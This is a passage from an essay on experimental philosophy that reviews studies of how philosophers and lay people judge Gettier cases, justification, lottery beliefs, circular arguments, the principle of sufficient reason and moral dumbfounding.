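The comparison has an obvious weakness, which is that nobody can check by observation whether Smith knew. A radiologist who sees a tumour, by contrast, may later hear from a surgeon whether it was there, and can learn from any mistake. Ho admits that philosophers have no agreed way to tell when their reflection has reached the right result, and that what they count as a good argument is largely a matter of consensus.

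Studies suggest that philosophers' training reduces some errors in judgment but not others. Daily Nous' *Philosophers, Concepts, and Cognitive Biases* describes research in which philosophers were better than psychology students at ignoring a word's associations when they were irrelevant in context, but just as likely to make a related mistake when a word appeared in one of its less common senses. That mistake is especially likely in stories that separate features which normally go together, as Gettier cases do. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that philosophers' biases about moral dilemmas persisted despite their training, even when they reflected. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, consider the question of expert intuitions in ethics far from settled.

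The cross-cultural study of Paul and his wife provides some indirect support for the expertise defence. Participants took a three-question reflection test whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Those who got all three right had about twice the odds of denying that Paul knew as those who got none right. Careful thinkers may be more likely to notice that the hospital was talking about a different woman. But other academics are presumably careful thinkers too, and they still attributed knowledge in some cases where philosophers did not.

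*Philosophical expertise under the microscope* (2020) argues that philosophers should assess the expertise defence separately for each kind of judgment, rather than accept or reject it as a whole. The evidence on judgments about knowledge fits this advice. Experts seem better than lay people at judging the coin toss and less easily swayed by a reminder of possible error, but their judgments about fake barns do not match the standard view in their profession.

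### Selection and indoctrination

Even a large difference between philosophers and other people would not show that training caused it. Suppose that 60 out of 100 new students think Smith does not know and 40 think he does. If 30 of the first group become philosophers but only 5 of the second do, because the rest find the discussion misguided, then 86 per cent of the resulting philosophers will agree with Gettier, even though nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

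Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich once suggested that selection by intuition might help explain why relatively few women are in philosophy. Some early studies had found that men and women judged philosophical cases differently, and women might leave if their teachers treated their judgments as mistakes. Later evidence does not support this explanation for Gettier cases. Among the 2,230 participants in *The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia*, women were just as likely as men to deny that Paul knew, after the researchers controlled for other differences between participants. Philosophy could still select for people who agree with Gettier, but for reasons unrelated to gender.

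Another worry is indoctrination, since students might begin with varied judgments and adopt their teachers' verdict because lecturers and textbooks treat it as obvious. Selection and indoctrination would both produce agreement among philosophers whether or not the verdict was correct.

Ho proposes to test for indoctrination by giving academics from other fields some philosophical training. Ho thinks they would be unlikely to accept a verdict just because a teacher endorsed it, since they are used to thinking critically and start out more sceptical than philosophers. If they came to agree with philosophers, that would support the philosophers' verdict.

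Testing the same people before and after training would deal with selection, as long as few of them dropped out. But it would not clearly separate learning from indoctrination, because both would make people agree with their teachers. A better experiment would also teach a second group, with equal skill, that Smith does know. If each group came to agree with its own teacher, we would learn only that people can be persuaded. One of Ho's suggested designs comes close to this, since it would pair each story with an argument for or against knowledge.

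### Are Gettier cases too unusual to judge?

In a 2017 book, Machery argued that philosophers should stop using cases like Gettier's because such cases tend to have features that disturb people's judgment. Irrelevant details may influence people, the situation may be unlike any they normally judge, or the story may separate things that normally go together. Dutilh Novaes also doubts that intuitions are reliable about the increasingly artificial stories philosophers invented after Gettier, such as the one about fake barns.

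Hawke and Schoonen reply that some Gettier cases are not unusual in a worrying way. They divide Paul's story into two parts. In the first, Paul phones a hospital and hears about a patient called Mary Jones, who is not his wife, so it is easy to see that he has not learned anything about his wife from the call. In the second, his wife is a patient at a different hospital, so it is easy to see that his belief is true. Putting the two parts together does not make either judgment harder.

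People often judge similar situations in everyday life. In one of Hawke and Schoonen's examples, Ann asks Bob whether Carol eats meat, and Bob, who is thinking of a different Carol, says that Carol is a vegetarian. Ann does not seem to have learned whether her own Carol eats meat, even if her Carol is a vegetarian.

The same approach helps with the worry about separating things that normally go together. Justified beliefs are normally true, but people easily judge that someone with a justified false belief lacks knowledge. Hawke and Schoonen think that having a source with no information about the matter is as clear a sign that someone lacks knowledge as having a false belief.

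A defender of the JTB account might object to how they divide Paul's story. Many readers who learn that the patient is another woman will assume that Paul's wife is not in hospital, so they may deny that he knows only because they think his belief is false. The example of the two Carols avoids this objection, since nothing suggests that Ann's Carol eats meat. But if her Carol is a vegetarian, Ann's case is itself a Gettier case, and someone who thinks Smith knows can say that Ann knows too. The example answers Machery's worry by showing that Gettier cases can be ordinary, but it is not independent evidence that the usual verdict is correct.

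Hawke and Schoonen do not extend their defence to the fake barns, and they accept part of Machery's conclusion, that philosophers may be unable to establish very ambitious claims about what is true in every possible situation, even if people judge ordinary cases well. This affects Gettier less than it affects those who tried to improve on the JTB account. Gettier's counterexample can be as ordinary as a confused phone call, but a new definition has to be right about every possible case, including strange ones that nobody can judge with confidence.

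### Arguments instead of intuitions

Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch reject the first premise of the argument from variation. They think philosophers support their verdicts about cases with arguments, not intuitions, so it doesn't matter whether intuitions are reliable. This contradicts a common description of philosophy. *Evaluative experiences*, for example, quotes Alvin Goldman on philosophers' "extensive and avowed reliance on intuition".

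Gettier's own paper fits Cappelen and Deutsch's view fairly well. He says it is clear that Smith does not know, but he also gives a reason, that Smith counted the wrong man's coins. Goldman's fake barn paper fits less well, because he describes what people would be inclined to say about Henry and then looks for a theory to explain it. In the PhilPapers survey, about half of respondents counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 29 per cent rejected it. This is some evidence against Cappelen and Deutsch, although philosophers may be wrong about how they work.

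Gettier's reason supports his verdict only if a person lacks knowledge whenever their evidence has nothing to do with why their belief is true. Their view therefore also invites the familiar question of what supports that claim. If the answer is that it seems obvious, intuitions are still serving as evidence, but for the claim rather than directly for the verdict. If the answer is another argument, a critic can ask about its premises too.

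Deutsch (2023), in *Arguments All the Way Down*, accepts this regress and borrows a solution from Peter Klein's infinitism. According to Deutsch's "methodological infinitism", philosophers argue for their claims, are disposed to argue for the premises of those arguments, and would go on in the same way without end. Because this view describes how philosophers behave rather than what justifies their beliefs, it avoids some of the objections to Klein, such as the objection that seeing a computer can justify someone in believing it is there without any argument. Deutsch allows that intuitions might be good evidence and claims only that philosophers do not treat them that way.

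Methodological infinitism does not fully answer the experimental critics, because it is only about behaviour. Every published argument stops somewhere, and its author expects readers to accept the premises at that point. If experiments showed that most people reject one of those premises, or accept it only when the stories are presented in a certain order, the author would have a problem whether or not anyone called the premise an intuition.

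Cappelen and Deutsch are right, however, that a verdict with a reason is better supported than a bare reaction. Someone who disagrees with Gettier about Smith, as Hetherington and Sartwell do, can examine Gettier's reason and say what is wrong with it. The number of people who share Gettier's reaction does not settle whether they are right.

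## How people judge justification, circles and stopping points

Most experiments on Gettier cases give a character good reasons for a true belief and then add some luck, so they reveal little about how much the reasons matter to people. One exception is Starmans and Friedman's story about Jane's cash register. Far fewer participants said she knew what was in the register if she had left it open for half an hour. In later studies, researchers have looked at everyday beliefs and asked people directly whether a belief is justified. There is also some evidence about what people think of circular arguments and what they do when they run out of reasons.

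### Varying belief, truth and justification

In a 2026 experiment, Fischer, Erhardt and colleagues, in *Justified True Belief revisited*, varied all three parts of the JTB account independently. Their 1,295 participants were American adults who matched the population in age, gender and party. Each read 16 short descriptions of a man called Steve and answered whether he knows a scientific claim. The claim was either that nitrous oxide emissions accelerate climate change or that an invented astrophysical phenomenon, "Galactic Pulse", exists. The descriptions varied in three main ways:

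- **Belief:** Steve is confident of the claim or uncertain about it.
- **Truth:** the claim is true or false.
- **Justification:** Steve has read many high-quality studies or a few preliminary ones, or he has heard the claim from most or a few of his friends in his own party, or from most or a few acquaintances in an opposing party.

Making Steve uncertain lowered the share of answers that attributed knowledge by about 42 percentage points, averaged over all the other variations. Making the claim true raised it by about 18 points. In the preprint's abstract, the effect of justification is 0 to 5 points, but the separate results for each topic are slightly larger. Grounds weaker than high-quality studies lowered attributions by 7 to 9 points for Galactic Pulse and 4 to 6 points for climate change, though most of these differences were not statistically significant.

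| Steve's belief | The claim | Steve's grounds | Predicted share who say he knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | True | A few preliminary studies | 74% (Galactic Pulse) |
| Confident | True | A few friends or acquaintances | 72% (Galactic Pulse) |
| Confident | False | Any of the six | About 47–50% |
| Uncertain | True | Many high-quality studies | 31% |
| Uncertain | True | Friends or acquaintances | About 21–25% |

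Fischer and colleagues conclude that the everyday idea of knowledge is closer to "strong belief with optional truth" than to justified true belief. Their results do suggest that people set a low standard for justification, since most said that Steve knew something he had heard from a few acquaintances. But there are three reasons to think justification matters more than the averages suggest.

The margin of error on each comparison was about 7 points, so the climate results are compatible with no effect of justification or with one of more than 10 points. The effects also did not differ significantly between the two topics. The experiment therefore does not show that people care about evidence in astrophysics but not in climate science.

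Second, an average over all the descriptions is a poor test of the JTB account, because on that account better reasons can turn a belief into knowledge only if the belief is true and Steve holds it. Steve was both right and confident in only a quarter of the possible combinations, so even if every participant had followed the account perfectly, replacing bad reasons with good ones would have raised the average by only 25 points. For Galactic Pulse, weak grounds counted against Steve more when the claim was true and when he was confident, as the account predicts.

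Third, Steve always had some source for the claim. Someone who thinks knowledge requires justification, but accepts hearsay as justification, would give the same answer for all six kinds of grounds. Jane's story is a stronger test in this respect, because the register had been open for half an hour and she had little reason to think the money was still there.

### Does "knows" mean "is sure"?

The large effect of belief is consistent with the JTB account. If believing something means being settled on it, a man who is uncertain whether Galactic Pulse exists does not believe that it does, so the account implies that he doesn't know it. The surprising result is that about half of the answers attributed knowledge of a false claim to Steve when he was confident.

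One explanation is that many participants took "Steve knows" to mean "Steve is sure". The main question offered only "yes" and "no", so participants couldn't say that Steve thought he knew but was wrong. About half of the lay people in Starmans and Friedman's comparison with academics also attributed knowledge when a belief was false. Few participants did so in the story of Peter's watch, which offered "only thinks" as an answer. The stories also differed, but this contrast is a good reason to suspect that the wording inflated the figure for Steve. Protagonist projection would have the same effect.

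The "is sure" reading cannot explain all the answers. If everyone had taken "knows" to mean "is sure", the truth of the claim would not have affected their answers. But when Steve was confident, attributions of knowledge were more than 20 points higher for true claims than for false ones. Some participants probably used "knows" strictly and others loosely.

Fischer and colleagues suggest instead that strong belief may signal competence or trustworthiness. A reader might assume that a confident person has better evidence than the description mentions. Part of the apparent effect of belief would then be an effect of justification.

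They also think their results help explain why people accept poorly supported claims about vaccines and climate change. Whether the results do so depends on which reading is right. Someone can say Steve is sure of a false claim without believing the claim or relying on him. Asking participants whether they would act on Steve's word would test this more directly.

### Lottery tickets and the word "justified"

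Other researchers have asked people directly whether a belief is justified, often using lotteries. Suppose Harry has a lottery ticket with one chance in 14 million of winning. He missed the draw, but he concludes from the odds that his ticket has lost. In another version, he sees on the news that the winning numbers are not his.

Many philosophers think that Harry can know from the news report that his ticket has lost, but not from the odds alone. Some also deny that the odds justify him in believing it. This follows from Martin Smith's account, which makes justification depend on how much explanation an error would need. If the news had reported the wrong numbers, something would have had to go wrong. If Harry's ticket had won, nothing would need explaining, because some combination of numbers had to come up.

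Lay people mostly disagree with Smith about justification. In studies by Turri and Ori Friedman, and in one that Smith ran with Philip Ebert and Ian Durbach, participants generally called the belief justified on either kind of evidence. This fits the view that a belief is justified when it is probable enough. That view implies that a person could be justified in believing of each lottery ticket that it has lost, even if they know that one of them has won.

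In *Epistemic Justification and the Folk Conceptual Gap*, Mortini doubts that such studies measure what philosophers mean by justification. None of the studies explained the term to participants. In one large collection of English texts, 91 per cent of the uses of "justified belief" came from philosophical writing. Outside philosophy, people use "justified" mainly for actions and emotions, as in "her anger was justified".

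The problem is clearest in a story from a study by Nolte, Rose and Turri. The police have strong evidence that Andy's daughter committed a serious crime, but Andy feels she must be innocent, and he is right. A participant who says Andy is "justified" in believing this may mean that a father ought to stand by his daughter, not that he has good evidence. In a second experiment, the researchers asked whether the *evidence* justified Andy. Mortini accepts that this wording may be more precise, but points out that it assumes justification is a matter of evidence, which reliabilists deny.

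He considers the lottery studies less vulnerable. Harry has no obvious moral reason to think that his ticket has lost, and participants' answers changed with the size of the lottery, as one would expect if they were judging the evidence.

Mortini recommends explaining the concept of justification to participants first, but any explanation detailed enough to be useful is likely to favour one theory of it. If an experimenter tells participants that a justified belief is one supported by good evidence, the experimenter can no longer use their answers to decide whether justification depends on evidence or reliability.

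His criticism also affects some of the Gettier experiments. The Canadian students who rated beliefs in Gettier cases as well justified may have meant only that nobody could blame the characters. But the criticism applies more to the word "justified" than to the idea. People can tell good reasons from bad ones without using the word, and Jane's open cash register changed their judgments even though the question did not mention justification.

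### The lack of a direct test of the trilemma

No published experiment seems to have presented ordinary people with all three outcomes of the trilemma and asked whether any outcome leaves a belief justified. The PhilPapers survey comes closest, but it asked philosophers which theory of justification they favoured, not how they judged particular chains of reasons.

A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Participants could read about someone who is repeatedly asked "Why do you believe that?" In one version she eventually repeats an earlier reason, in another she stops giving reasons, and in a third she always has a new one. Researchers could then ask whether her original belief was reasonable and, separately, whether she had defended it well.

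Without such an experiment, there is only indirect evidence about each part of the trilemma. Much of it concerns explanation, which accounts for why something is so, rather than justification, which gives someone reason to think that it is so. For example, a fire explains the smoke above a hill, while the smoke gives an observer reason to believe that there is a fire.

People do not always distinguish explaining a claim from justifying it. In *Argumentative Thinking*, Rips (2009) reviews research in which students considered questions such as why released prisoners return to crime. The students often confused evidence that a theory was true with the theory's own account of what happens, even when the researchers supplied the arguments. Studies of explanation may therefore be informative about how people think about reasons in general, but they cannot show that people judge explanations and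 justifications by the same standards.

### The demand for an explanation

The trilemma starts from Albert's rule, which demands a justification for every belief. This rule is related to the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that every fact has an explanation. In *The Principle of Sufficient Reason in ordinary cognition*, Partington, Vesga and Nichols (2022) found across four studies with 1,007 Americans that people consistently assume something like this principle.

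In the studies reported in *Is the cosmological argument intuitive?* (Nichols and Steinberg, 2025), participants first said whether they agreed with a statement, such as that balloons lose helium. Those who agreed then rated the claim that there must be an explanation or reason why balloons lose helium, and they tended to agree with that too. They gave similar answers about facts that the researchers picked at random from Wikipedia.

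People also distinguished between whether an explanation exists and whether anyone can find it. They agreed more strongly that there must be a reason why ancient people built Stonehenge than that it is possible for us to know the reason. They also did not think every explanation was worth having. When shown a picture of a smiling woman with a dog, they agreed that there must be an explanation of why she enjoys holding it, but they did not place much value on hearing it.

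Children give similar answers. In *But Why?*, Flanagan, Vesga and colleagues (2025) asked 80 children aged six to nine which of two people they agreed with. One said that a fact must have an explanation, even if nobody knows what it is, and the other said that it might not have one. Children of all ages sided with the first person. Those aged seven and over made an exception for coincidences, but the six-year-olds did not.

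The Stonehenge result counts against concluding that people accept Albert's rule, because it shows people accepting explanations that may never be known. The rule requires believers to find justifications for their beliefs, and an unknown explanation cannot help them do that. Such an explanation would not satisfy an infinitist like Klein either, because he requires the reasons in an endless series to be available to the believer.

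The same results do suggest that many people face a regress of explanations, whether or not they notice it. If every fact has an explanation, and each explanation is itself a fact, then each explanation needs an explanation too. Philosophers have often ended this regress with God, whose existence they took to be necessary and therefore to explain itself. But most people who believed in God agreed that there must be an explanation of why God exists. Nichols and Steinberg also asked 187 Americans whether there could be a universe without God, and the respondents tended to agree that there could. Together, these answers suggest that people expect an explanation even for God's existence and don't treat it as self-explanatory.

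However, people do not seem to hold the principle very rigidly. The same 187 participants were close to neutral, on average, about whether there could be a universe in which some things had no explanation, but they tended to deny that there could be one in which 1 did not equal 1. *Explaining value*, which reports four further studies, found that adults were less willing to say that moral and aesthetic claims must have an explanation than to say this of descriptive claims.

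### Circular arguments

There is more direct evidence about circles, because psychologists have studied people's reactions to circular *arguments*, which are attempts to justify something. Rips investigated three features that might make an argument seem circular:

- It repeats an earlier claim.
- The repetition comes in the same line of support, so that the claim helps to support itself.
- The people arguing have not already agreed on the repeated claim.

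Suppose someone says that a river is unsafe because the fish are dying, and that the fish are dying because the river is unsafe. This argument is circular because the claim that the river is unsafe is part of its own support. If the second statement were instead that the council should put up a sign because the river is unsafe, the argument would repeat the claim without being circular.

When Rips asked people whether arguments were circular, their answers depended heavily on whether a claim was repeated and whether the repetition came in the same line of support. Whether the claim rested on agreed information mattered very little. When he asked whether the arguments were *reasonable*, repetition still mattered, but so did agreed information, and whether the repetition came in the same line of support made relatively little difference.

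People can therefore recognise a circle, but they do not judge an argument only by its structure. Their attention to shared assumptions resembles Michael Williams's view that some claims need no defence until someone raises a specific doubt. But a claim that people agree on may still be false. These experiments also concern how well people argue with one another, and someone who argues in a circle may have better reasons that they failed to mention.

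Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The rationality of informal argumentation*, offer a theory of why people might reasonably accept some arguments that textbooks call fallacies. They hold that arguments of the same form can differ in strength because of their content, and use probability theory to measure the difference.

For example, a man phones Lena and says that he works for her bank. She can believe him, he says, because bank employees are honest. This is circular, since his honesty is supposed to support his claim to work for the bank, and his job is supposed to support his honesty. Suppose that Lena initially thinks it equally likely that he works for the bank and that he doesn't, and that anyone from the bank would say so. How much his statement should move her depends on how likely someone else would be to say the same thing:

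| Chance that a caller from elsewhere would claim to be from the bank | Probability that he is from the bank |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

The argument has the same form in every row, but it gives no support in the first and fairly strong support in the last. The difference comes from the new information that the man said he was from the bank, and the circularity adds nothing to it. A Bayesian account can therefore explain why some circular-sounding arguments persuade sensible people, but it does not show that beliefs can create support for one another without such information.

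Rips thinks that begging the question is a structural fault, and that analysing it that way reveals more than analysing it with probabilities. He also notes that the probabilities in such models are the reasoner's own, so a person can follow the rules perfectly and still be badly wrong about the world, as Lena would be if she thought that fraudsters rarely pretend to be from banks. Rips suggests combining the two approaches. The structure of the argument shows that the caller has offered no independent support for his honesty, and the probabilities show how much his statement should count as evidence anyway.

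Even young children seem to notice when an argument is circular. The British Psychological Society describes a study in which children and adults chose between circular arguments ("it's in the box because that's where it is") and arguments from perception ("it's in the box because I saw it there"). The researchers concluded that children have basic skills for evaluating arguments from at least the age of three.

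Older children chose more consistently, but not always correctly. A minority of the four- and five-year-olds, and of the adults, chose the circular argument every time, which none of the three-year-olds did. Because the children were judging arguments rather than explanations, the study bears directly on justification. But they were comparing arguments, so a preference for "I saw it" shows that a circular argument seems worse than a good one, not that it seems to provide no support.

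Education does not reliably protect against circular reasoning either. *The Problem of Circularity in Evidence, Argument, and Explanation* (2011) reviews recent complaints that psychologists' own research contains circular arguments, and considers whether circularity is their real flaw.

### What people accept as a reason

Foundationalists think that a chain of reasons can end in something other than a belief, such as the experience of seeing a cup. In *Reasons and Basing in Commonsense Epistemology*, Turri tested whether ordinary people count such things as reasons. In his story, Victor is sitting on his patio when he seems to see a reddish animal with pointy ears and a bushy tail, and he concludes that it is a fox. He is right in one version and wrong in another. In a third, he is a brain in a vat, and scientists are producing his experiences with a computer.

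The 184 participants then decided which of ten items were among Victor's reasons. The list included his sensory experiences, his background knowledge of what foxes look like, the animal itself and the fact that there is a fox. Turri concludes that people count both psychological and non-psychological things as reasons. At least as a description of how people ordinarily talk, Davidson's claim that only a belief can be a reason for another belief fits badly with this conclusion.

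The experiment about Victor gives foundationalists only limited support, because participants said what his reasons were, not whether those reasons were good enough or needed further support. In Turri's other experiment, people agreed that a juror had based her conclusion partly on a photograph when it made a difference to her thinking, and disagreed when it didn't. But a bad photograph or a prejudice can also make a difference to someone's thinking, so judging that a person relied on something is different from judging that it was a good reason.

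Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023), in *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science*, come closer to asking which reasons people consider good. They ran three studies with 707 participants in total. In the first, Americans rated possible reasons for believing something, including:

- scientific evidence or consensus,
- scripture or a religious leader,
- the beliefs of loved ones,
- the thought that believing it encourages people to be good,
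- a feeling in one's heart or gut that it is true, and
- its ability to explain many things.

One group rated reasons for claims about both science and religion, so the researchers could compare each person's answers across the two. Another group imagined being in a school laboratory or a place of worship. Evidence and explanatory power were the main reasons in both domains, but thinking about religion made people more willing to accept reasons based on ethics, loved ones and feelings.

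The second study compared particular scientific and religious beliefs that people held with equal confidence and found the same differences, so the differences do not arise just because people are surer of one kind of belief. The two kinds of belief also differed in how important they were to people, how open people were to revising them and how objective they seemed.

The position a person takes on a subject also matters. In the third study, beliefs that went against the scientific consensus on topics such as climate change and vaccination often resembled religious beliefs in these respects. The belief that there is no God was more like a belief about science. Metz and colleagues suggest that people have several frameworks for holding and justifying beliefs and switch between them.

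These studies show what people accept as a first reason, but they might not stop there. Someone who believes a claim because her parents do can still be asked why she trusts her parents. "It feels true in my heart" sounds more like a final answer, but the researchers did not ask participants what they would say next. The studies also show that people consider a claim's explanatory power a reason to believe it. This is one place where explanation and justification are connected, since a theory's ability to explain the evidence can be a reason to accept it.

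Metz and colleagues describe earlier research that is more relevant to stopping points. People found "it's a mystery" a more acceptable answer to why Jesus turned water into wine than to why the moon causes tides. This finding is about explanation, though, and a believer who cannot explain a miracle may still think that scripture is good evidence that it happened. In another study, people saw declining to look for further evidence or explanation as a sign of commitment to religion, and looking for more as a sign of commitment to science. So whether it seems proper to stop appears to depend partly on the kind of belief.

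### When moral reasons run out

Research on moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgment although they can no longer give a reason for it, comes closest to reproducing the trilemma. In a 2000 study, the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy interviewed American students about actions that most people find disgusting but that seemed to harm nobody. In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, decide to have sex once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret.

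Students typically said that this was wrong and gave reasons, such as the danger of having a child with a genetic disorder. The interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out each reason. Many students gave up their reasons but kept their judgment, saying that they just knew it was wrong.

Albert would call this dogmatism, and it does show that people can stay confident after they stop answering. But some of the students may still have had reasons. Edward Royzman and his colleagues argued in 2015 that many people do not believe Julie and Mark's decision was harmless, whatever the story says. Someone who thinks incest is likely to damage a family still has a reason, even if an interviewer refuses to accept it. People may also reasonably condemn a risky action that turned out well, as they do with drunk driving.

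Even real dumbfounding would not show that the judgment was unjustified. A student might have good reasons that she has forgotten or cannot put into words. But if her judgment survives the loss of every reason she stated, it may never have depended on them. Disgust could have produced it, and she could have looked for reasons afterwards. In Turri's juror story, people judged that a photograph that made no difference to a conclusion was not part of its basis. By that standard, a reason the student can give up without changing her judgment was probably not part of its basis.

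Moral judgments may also be a special case. People are less willing to say that a moral claim must have an explanation, so they may be more comfortable stopping at one than at a claim about balloons. This is still an inference from explanation to justification, but it is easier to defend than usual because people often justify the judgment that an action is wrong by explaining why it is wrong. A study that pressed people for reasons in the same way about ordinary facts, such as what is on a kitchen table, would better show how they handle the trilemma.
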